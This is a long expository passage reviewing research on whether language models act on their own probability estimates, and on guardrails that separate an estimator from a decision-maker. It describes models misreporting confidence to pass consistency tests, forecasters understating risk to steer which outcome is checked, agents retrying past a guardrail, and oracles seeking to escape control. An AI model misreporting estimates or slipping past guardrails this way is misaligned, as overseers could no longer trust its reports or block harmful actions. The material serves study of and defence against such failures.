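The models' reported costs predicted their decisions poorly, and usually exaggerated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions used to test them. The prompt also asked what the costs "should be", which a model could answer sincerely without describing its own behavior. A high score does not always mean that a model weighed the costs carefully, because in some tasks models deferred almost every time, and a very low deferral cost easily explains that.

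Stating costs in the prompt usually moved the implied ratios toward the stated ones, but the implied ratios often fell short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the stated ratios most often, and DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often.

Given accurate probabilities, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. The prompt was meant to correct only the probabilities, but it also changed the implied costs. Probabilities and costs are separate in the theory, but a prompt that changes one may change the other.

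### Why choices alone do not reveal costs

The same referral can fit different combinations of probability and cost. A model that refers a patient may have acted on a 15% probability with a cost ratio of 10, or on a 50% probability with a ratio of 1, where referring the patient and sending them home are equally good. The problem was reversed for Savage's bettor, described earlier, because an unknown value of money distorted the probability inferred from a bet.

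Asking for the probability solves this only if the model acts on that probability. Suppose a model starts referring patients when its stated probability reaches 9.1%, or odds of 1 to 10.

| Probability the model actually acts on at that point | Actual cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 9.1% | 10 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

An analyst who trusts the stated probability would infer a ratio of 10 in all three cases. In general, if a model acts on odds that are k times its stated odds, the inferred ratio is k times the true ratio.

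Yamin and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to errors in the stated probabilities. The typical inferred ratio changed by at most 2.5% when they added random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, and by less than 2% when they averaged five answers to the same question. These checks suggest that random errors, which tend to cancel out, have little effect on the ratio, but they do not cover the case of a model that consistently understates its probabilities.

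If a model followed each cost ratio in its prompt exactly but understated the odds by a factor of five, its inferred ratios would all be five times too high. In the triage results, the GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning showed no such gap over most of the range. Their stated probabilities are therefore probably close to the ones they use when a prompt gives them costs, though they may still decide differently when the prompt gives no costs.

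Misstated probabilities could also explain the weak response of the Claude models. Suppose a model acts on a 1% probability but reports 9%, and similarly moderates its other extreme probabilities. If it followed a stated ratio of 100 exactly, it would start referring patients when its reported probability reached 9%, and the analyst would infer a ratio of about 10.

### Testing the stated probabilities

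An earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), developed tests of whether a model's stated probabilities could be the ones it uses to make decisions. It used the same four diagnosis tasks and four models, for a total of 16 combinations.

The main test is whether a model's action reveals anything about the patient that its stated probability does not. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 15% chance of a disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 12 of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 3 of the cleared patients do, the model must have used information in its decisions that its 15% estimate did not reflect. All 16 combinations failed this test. A model could fail just by rounding 12% and 18% to 15%, so the size of the failure matters. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the average squared error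 in predicting the disease by about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama.

A second test checks whether a higher stated probability shifts choices toward actions that are better if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with passing, and Llama failed on fever.

A third test repeated the question but told the model that it would be scored by squared error, under which honest reporting is best. Three models' answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question unchanged, but Llama's changed considerably more.

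The last test checks whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. If 40% of a group smoke, and the risk is 30% for smokers and 5% for the others, the risk for the whole group should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The language models' answers were typically much less consistent than those of a statistical model trained on accurate probabilities. Language models that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

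Yamin and colleagues proved that a model passes the first two tests if and only if some roughly rational decision-maker, with some set of costs, could hold the stated probabilities and behave as the model does. This does not show that the model itself uses those probabilities, and a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its probabilities.

The first two tests cannot detect the consistent understatement that distorts inferred costs. If a model always states one fifth of the odds it acts on, its stated odds still contain the same information and still rise and fall with its choices. The model would pass both tests, but the inferred cost ratio would be five times too high.

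A hospital that only wants good referrals can avoid this problem. Yamin and colleagues suggest that it choose its own cost ratio, have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, and use those cases to tune the threshold. Like the tuned thresholds described earlier, this compensates for consistent errors only while those errors stay the same. The hospital still needs correct labels for the reviewed cases, and clinicians may disagree about them, as they did about the asthma patient.

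## Whether language models act on their own probability estimates

In the triage studies, researchers had to infer from a model's choices how heavily it weighed each type of error, so an odd choice could reflect either an unusual weighting or a misreported probability. Telling the model the penalty for a mistake makes for a cleaner test. If the model then reports how likely it is to be right, researchers can work out which choice follows and check whether the model makes it.

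### Stated penalties

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* As in the scoring described earlier, each wrong answer carried a stated penalty and abstaining scored 0. The penalties ranged from 0.1, where a model should answer if it is at least 9% sure, to 100, where it should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions.

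Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained or their stated confidence. They still answered almost everything, even at penalties where they should have abstained often, given that confidence. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer. They counted a model's answer only if its stated confidence met the threshold. The table shows average scores on HLE for penalties of 10 or more, on a scale where never answering scores 0 and always being wrong scores close to −1.

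| Model | Model decides | Rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The rule raised the scores of all ten models in this comparison, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not acted on. But all ten scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. The remaining loss comes from overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence averaged 85% on questions it mostly got wrong, and even a correct rule leads a model to answer too often when its confidence is that inflated.

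### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model may abstain often without adjusting to the penalty for wrong answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this using Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the scoring rule in the question. The prompts instructed the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold, such as 75%. Some prompts also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates for 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions.

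| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when they should have abstained more.

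The flat rates in the bottom row could be consistent with obedience, since a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all three thresholds. But such low estimates would not explain the individual decisions without the line. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, the model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one, and no fixed estimate of its chances could justify both choices.

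Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate probabilities. He showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. Yet when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

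As in RiskEval, applying the threshold outside the model helped, but the benefit depended on the threshold and the calibration data. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and recalibrated that probability using graded answers. At the 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions, compared with 7% for the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line, and scored clearly higher. At 75%, there was no clear difference. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another set at the 75% threshold, the method answered too many questions and scored worse than never answering.

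### Evidence that confidence does drive decisions

Other experiments found a closer link between confidence and action. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

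They next directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could edit. They computed the average difference in activity between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions where it only slightly did. Adding this difference while the model worked on new questions cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

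This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the model acts on an estimate of whether its answer is right, because the researchers built the edit from the model's preference for answering over abstaining. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it abstained most and 53.7% when it abstained least, so the edit mostly changed the model's tendency to answer.

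When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated confidence, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right points. The fitted relationship was roughly

threshold at which it abstains half the time = 1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should answer whenever the threshold is below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. It behaved as if wrong answers were costlier than the instruction implied.

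Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it failed, and each model was unable to do half of the tasks. The models nearly always accepted when their stated chance was above a cutoff and declined when it was below, so the researchers called their decisions approximately rational. The models still chose badly because they were overconfident. GPT-4.1 made almost no profit even after repeated failures, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and its profits rose.

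### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In the contract experiment, the models always stood to gain or lose $1. A model that used a 70% cutoff whatever the stakes would pass Barkan and colleagues' test but fail RiskEval, where the right cutoff ranges from 9% to 99%. The models also stated their chance of success and their decision in a single reply, which makes it easier to keep the two consistent.

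Prompt wording also affects whether models abstain. Kumaran and colleagues told models to rate their confidence silently and then compare it with the threshold, while RiskEval gave only a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Even with the explicit instructions, Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention when the threshold was 100%. Their Gemma result therefore shows what the model can do with a favorable prompt, which may be far from what it usually does.

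The studies also tested different models. Moon's main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, four frontier models abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough.

More reasoning helps a model turn a given probability into an action. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a probability and the two costs and asked for the better action. It chose correctly 88% of the time without reasoning and every time with medium reasoning effort. Reasoning seems to help less when a model has to judge its own knowledge, since the two reasoning models in RiskEval's main results also kept answering when penalties were high. Those models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

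### Splitting a bad decision into two parts

Sun and colleagues also developed a way to measure how much of a model's loss comes from a wrong probability and how much from a wrong use of it. Let p* be the true probability, and let L(a, p*) be the expected loss of action a. The method compares three actions:

- a*, the best action given the true probability
- b, the best action given the probability the model stated
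- m, the action the model chose.

Regret is the extra expected loss from choosing m instead of a*. It splits into two terms:

total regret = L(m, p*) − L(a*, p*)

belief loss = L(b, p*) − L(a*, p*)

optimization residual = L(m, p*) − L(b, p*).

The last two add up to the first. The table applies them to the original patient, who has a 15% chance of an emergency. For this patient, the threshold is 9.1%, and referral has an expected loss 0.65 units lower than going home.

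| Stated probability | Action chosen | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Send home | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 20% | Send home | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5% | Refer | 0.65 | −0.65 | 0 |

In the last row, the model acts better than its stated probability would justify. A negative residual like this suggests that the decision drew on something other than that probability. A positive residual could mean either that the model miscalculated or that it acted on a different probability.

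Sun and colleagues generated artificial data so that they would know p* exactly. Each prompt listed past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, then described a new case. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability of the outcome and chose an action at nine thresholds from 10% to 90%. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash made no errors that added to regret at any threshold when they used reasoning. The table shows regret with five features, as a share of the maximum possible.

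| Model | Reasoning | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.093 |

On these harder problems, the frontier models with reasoning fell short mainly because of errors in their probability estimates. Turning reasoning off made GPT-5.5 much worse at acting on its estimates but hardly affected how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so.

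The belief losses have a fairly innocent explanation. In the artificial data, the probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not mention this. A model could instead estimate the probability from past cases with exactly the same features, but with five features there might be only about five of these, which makes the estimate noisy. When Sun and colleagues scored the models against these exact-match frequencies, average regret fell by a quarter, and GPT-5.5's regret with medium reasoning fell to about zero. GPT-5.5 had apparently calculated the frequencies correctly from the table but missed the simpler pattern. A good statistician would probably have looked for that pattern, but missing it is a much milder fault than misjudging the evidence.

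### Training beliefs, decisions or both

The same measurements can serve as training rewards. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in four ways:

- Belief training rewarded accurate probabilities.
- Decision training rewarded actions with low regret.
- Mixed training used half of the examples for each.
- Sequential training asked for a probability and then an action, and rewarded an accurate probability and an action that followed from it.

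In one task, the model read a description of the weather and decided whether to issue a hail warning. The table shows how much each method changed the results, and negative numbers are improvements. "Separate" means the model gave its probability and its action in different conversations, and "together" means it stated the probability first and then chose an action in the same conversation.

| Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate | Total regret, together |
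|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decision | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Mixed | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Sequential | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Belief training made the model's probabilities much more accurate, but the model used them only when they were in its context. Sequential training had the same weakness. Decision training produced the best actions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Its advantage also mostly disappeared when the model had to state a probability before acting, so asking such a model for its estimate first could make its decisions worse. Only mixed training worked well whether or not the model stated a probability first. Results were similar on a task based on clinical notes, though sequential training did best there when the model stated its probability first.

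The decision training covered nine thresholds, and correct choices at all nine would reveal the probability to within 10 percentage points. As the model's actions improved, they must therefore have contained more information about risk, even though the model did not learn to report that information as a number. This counts against the possibility, suggested by Sun and colleagues, that decision training may teach a shortcut that bypasses beliefs.

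The improvements carried over to some new decisions. On the artificial data, three of the methods did about as well at five new thresholds as at the four used in training, while decision training had no clear benefit at either set. On the clinical notes, decision and mixed training also reduced regret when the researchers added an option to defer. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, belief training improved the hail probabilities but made the warnings worse.

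Moon had less success in training OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds for answering questions. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from 5% without that request. The training had apparently made abstention depend on the form of the prompt.

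### Small models that contradict themselves

Organizations that must keep data on their own computers often use small models, which make more basic mistakes. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 areas, including medicine, finance and education. Each model first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation that added the costs, it gave a probability and an action together.

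In one case, a university can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above a threshold of 9.1%. Suppose a model first estimates that chance at 60%, then lowers it to 40% after seeing the costs and decides not to offer support. The model should not have changed its estimate, because the costs are not evidence about whether the student will drop out. It also should have offered support, because 40% is still far above the threshold.

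When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Introducing the costs also shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond the normal variation between repeated answers. Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8% of decisions for the three most capable models but left them common in the others.

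The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of consistent behavior. For the student, the target reply would be the model's original 60% estimate and the action that follows from it, which is to help. They did not use the true outcomes, so the training taught models to act on their estimates, including confident but wrong ones, without making those estimates more accurate.

Some models learned to give only the probability and action, and others to write out the calculation as well. After training with the written calculation, the three most capable models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions presented in familiar ways. Models that gave only the probability and action did nearly as well in five areas left out of training as in the others. Models had more difficulty when the costs were presented in new ways. For example, a model that had never seen costs presented as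 bets often failed to recognize the same problem in that form. When a whole type of presentation was left out of training, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such presentations than they had with step-by-step reasoning before training.

The stability of the probabilities showed the opposite pattern. New descriptions of the costs barely affected it, but the remaining shifts in probability were two to three times as large on new subjects. An organization that trains a model this way should therefore test it on both new subjects and new descriptions of the costs, because each test can expose a different error.

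### Noticing that a cost is missing

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models detect when a cost is missing from the prompt. They removed one or both costs from half of the cases and added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The right response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Without training, models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

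But models trained both to check for missing costs and to make the decision made more mistakes when both costs were present. The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first checks whether both costs are given. If one is missing, it reports its probability and names the missing cost. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second model, which writes out the calculation and decides. For five of the six model types, this combination was the most accurate, with 88% to 99% of cases fully correct, compared with 78% to 94% for a single model trained for both jobs.

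Stopping whenever a cost is missing is sometimes too strict. Almost nobody would dispute referring the earlier patient with a 60% chance of an emergency, whose break-even cost ratio was only 0.67. A more useful first model could report this ratio as well as which cost is missing. In ordinary use, people rarely state costs as numbers, so a system that required them would stop at almost every request.

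### What a stated probability reveals

A model's stated confidence may predict what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average. The pattern held for models with and without reasoning.

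This gap alone would not prove much, because if a model withheld every answer it rated below some cutoff, its ratings would predict its choices almost perfectly even if they were genuine estimates of being right. Kumaran also measured confidence by the probability that a model gives to its chosen option, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did. The part of the ratings not explained by this second measure still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (a median AUC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49, no better than chance). In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier could predict the later choice from internal activity with an AUC of 0.94 before the model had received the question about abstaining. The best AUC for correctness was about 0.66.

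A model can also contain useful information that doesn't control what it does. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten small models on answerable questions and questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. It compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain, just before the reply. The difference separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, but it still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Earlier parts of the network built up a tendency to answer, and later parts pushed toward abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier trained on the activity of these parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

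This matters little to a hospital that tunes its own threshold, but it can distort a cost ratio inferred from a model's choices. If a stated 80% partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer, then a model that answers only above 80% may not be treating a wrong answer as four times as bad as a right one is good. Cost ratios inferred from triage decisions could be distorted in the same way, but Kumaran studied models' confidence in their own answers, and a probability that a patient has an emergency may behave differently.

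## Separating the estimator from the decision-maker in AI systems

A language model that both estimates a probability and picks an action may not act on the probability it states. One response is to have one system propose actions, a second estimate the chance that each would do harm, and a fixed rule block any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. People can then inspect the threshold, but this works only if the estimator has no incentive to distort its estimates.

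### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, an estimator that answers questions with probabilities and is meant to have no goals. One part generates causal explanations of the data, favoring those that are simple and fit well. Another averages over these explanations to estimate the probability of an answer. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. It treats human writing as something to explain rather than imitate. If someone wrote that a drug is safe, possible explanations include that the drug is safe and that the writer wanted to sell it.

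Bengio and colleagues expect companies to keep building AI agents, which plan and act on their own, so they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents. For each action an agent proposes, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. They would adapt existing language models for this job in the short term, but in the long term they want to train the estimator from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals.

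*OSGuard* (2026) describes a simpler guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a language model sees the user's instruction, the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why and the agent can try again, up to a limit. The guardrail outputs a label, not a probability, so an operator cannot directly adjust the threshold for blocking an action. Retries also weaken the guardrail. If it wrongly allows 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five unsafe attempts has a 23% chance of getting one through.

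### A bound on the chance of harm

An estimator that averages over theories can understate a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for an estimate that would rarely fall below the true chance of harm.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
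| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 6.2%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 20% would allow the action. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.1, it keeps the first two and the estimate is 10%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three, the estimate is 60%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

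The guarantee is that if

α < δ × (initial probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. The observations do not have to be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. But the true theory must be on the list with a positive initial probability, and the system must calculate the probabilities of the theories exactly. A related result for independent observations uses the single theory with the highest product of probability and harm, which here is theory 3. It holds only after enough data, and the proof does not say how much is enough.

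Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, for up to 25 rounds, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was very small, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent received little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the plain average.

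The guarantee therefore requires a large sacrifice, at least in this game. It resembles the rule of worst-case expected utility discussed earlier, with a principled way to choose the range of probabilities. Like the cut-off for tiny probabilities, a limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If each round has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%.

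When the system learns about harm from records, the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data until the recording fails, so no amount of earlier data can favor the first. A small α keeps both theories under consideration. If the definition of harm includes tampering with the records, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt at tampering.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

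Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main theoretical result so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which addresses whether training could accidentally produce an estimator that hides danger to bring about some outcome. The main safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward or select a version of the estimator because of what happens after people use its predictions. The estimator can still learn to predict those consequences.

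The paper groups possible estimators by how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem is

probability of a dangerous estimator ≤ C × R.

If one estimator in a billion is dangerous (R) and training makes such estimators at most 1,000 times as common (C), the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error independently had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000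 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

This number is only an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. A single blind spot could cause all of the errors. If 1% of estimators failed to recognize harm that builds up gradually, about 1% might approve all 10,000 replies without any hidden plan. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Tests could show that R is too large, but they could not certify that it is small. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

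The guardrail in this paper compares releasing a prediction with withholding it, which is closer to the idea of necessity than a limit on total risk would be. However, it measures the difference in log-odds. Raising the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies the odds by ten, and so does raising it from 1% to 9.2%. The second increase adds about 9,000 times as much expected harm, but a threshold on log-odds treats them the same, except where the system rounds very small probabilities up to a minimum. A designer who wanted to minimize expected harm would use the difference in probabilities instead.

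### When the forecast selects the action

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they can fail to do so when the forecast affects which outcome people see. Suppose a company asks a forecaster how likely each of two projects is to succeed, carries out the one with the higher forecast, and grades the forecaster by the Brier score on that project alone. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 5% chance.

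| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project chosen | Expected Brier loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| 4% | 5% | B | 0.0475 | 5% |
| 60% | 61% | B | 0.361 | 5% |

An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because A's result is hard to predict. If the forecaster instead reports 4% for A, the company chooses B, which will almost certainly fail, and the expected loss drops to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Nobody tests the false forecast for A. Overstating B's chances instead would not reduce the loss, because the company would see B's result.

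*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states the general condition for honesty, using a model by Yiling Chen and Ian Kash. Let P hold the true probability of each outcome o under each action i, and let Q be the report. If D(i, Q) is the probability that the decision-maker chooses action i after seeing Q, and S(i, o, Q) is the resulting score, with higher scores better, the expected score is

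V(Q, P) = Σ D(i, Q) × Σ P(o | i) × S(i, o, Q),

where the first sum covers the actions and the second the outcomes. Honesty pays if V(P, P) is at least V(Q, P) for every Q. A standard scoring rule ignores D, which is how the forecaster gains in the example.

Markets have the same weakness. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* considers a manager who will hire whichever of two candidates has the higher market price. A trader who can profit by correcting the price for candidate A has a reason to push down the price for B, even if B is better. If A is then hired, the manipulation costs the trader nothing, because all trades on the rejected candidate are void. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every trader in such a market.

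Chen and colleagues showed that randomizing the decision can restore honesty. Suppose the company chooses the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, then divides the forecaster's loss by the probability of the choice it made. The expected loss for honest forecasts is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2875.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can no longer gain by steering the choice. Understating A's chance of success as 4% now raises the expected loss to 0.60. But the company has to carry out the worse project a tenth of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. Choosing at random less often would reduce that chance by less but make the forecaster's score vary more. This method is unsuitable if the worse option could kill someone.

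Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, avoid randomizing by giving the forecaster a share in the result. In a simple version, the forecaster recommends a project and reports its chance of success, r, then receives r × y − r²/2, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is p, the highest expected payment is p²/2, which the forecaster gets by reporting r = p. That is 0.18 for project A and 0.00125 for B, so the forecaster earns the most, on average, by recommending A and reporting 60%.

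They also proved that a scoring rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the forecaster a positive reason to be honest only about which action is best and what its expected utility is, not about the probability of a particular outcome. Expected utility reveals that probability when the only outcomes are success and failure, but not when there are more. In that case, people who weigh the outcomes differently could not reuse the forecast to make their own decisions, which would remove most of the benefit of separating probabilities from losses.

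The payment also gives the forecaster a stake in success as the company measures it. If that measure is a poor proxy, the forecaster will have an incentive to promote whatever the proxy rewards. Boutilier considers experts who already care which decision is made and proposes payments that offset this interest. Calculating those payments requires knowing what the expert stands to gain.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another repair, which is to make forecasters compete. At least two forecasters report on every option, the decision-maker takes the option with the most attractive forecast, and one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. Choosing an easily predicted option therefore cannot raise everyone's score, and in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action. Two copies of the same AI system might still cooperate if both had a reason besides their scores to favor a particular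 outcome.

Consequence-invariant training tries to remove the incentive by training the estimator on a fixed set of past data, so that its answers do not determine which outcomes count toward its score. The problem could return if developers later chose between versions of the estimator by their accuracy on the actions the guardrail had allowed. Blocking actions also limits what developers can learn. If a guardrail gives harmless actions a 30% chance of harm and blocks them all, developers will have no outcomes to show that the estimate was too high.

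### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, as when a doctor withholds treatment because a model predicts death. Suppose a published forecast that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw money, so that a forecast of q leads to a true probability of 0.2 + 0.5q. Only a forecast of 40% matches the resulting probability, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point. The expected Brier loss from forecasting q is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is 0.24 at the fixed point but 0.20 for a forecast of 0%. A forecaster that seeks only to minimize this loss will therefore report no risk when the actual risk is 20%.

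There may also be several fixed points. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic, and they panic whenever the published forecast of failure is 50% or higher. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate if published. A forecaster who aims only to be honest has no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice largely determines whether the bank fails.

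Under the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, the estimator would predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This stops it from choosing a forecast for its effects, but the answer may no longer be accurate once people read it. The 2026 paper instead has the estimator predict the effect of publishing each possible forecast. If several would come true if published, separate code picks one by a written criterion, such as the lowest chance of harm. This moves the choice from the estimator to the decision rule, where people can dispute it.

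An older idea is to restrict the answers an AI system can give. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke assume the worst case, in which a question-answering system is trying to escape human control and could do so by giving its operators a well-chosen answer. One of their designs lets the system choose only from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. This reduces its influence but rules out any answer that nobody had thought of.

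### Deciding for everyone who might be asking

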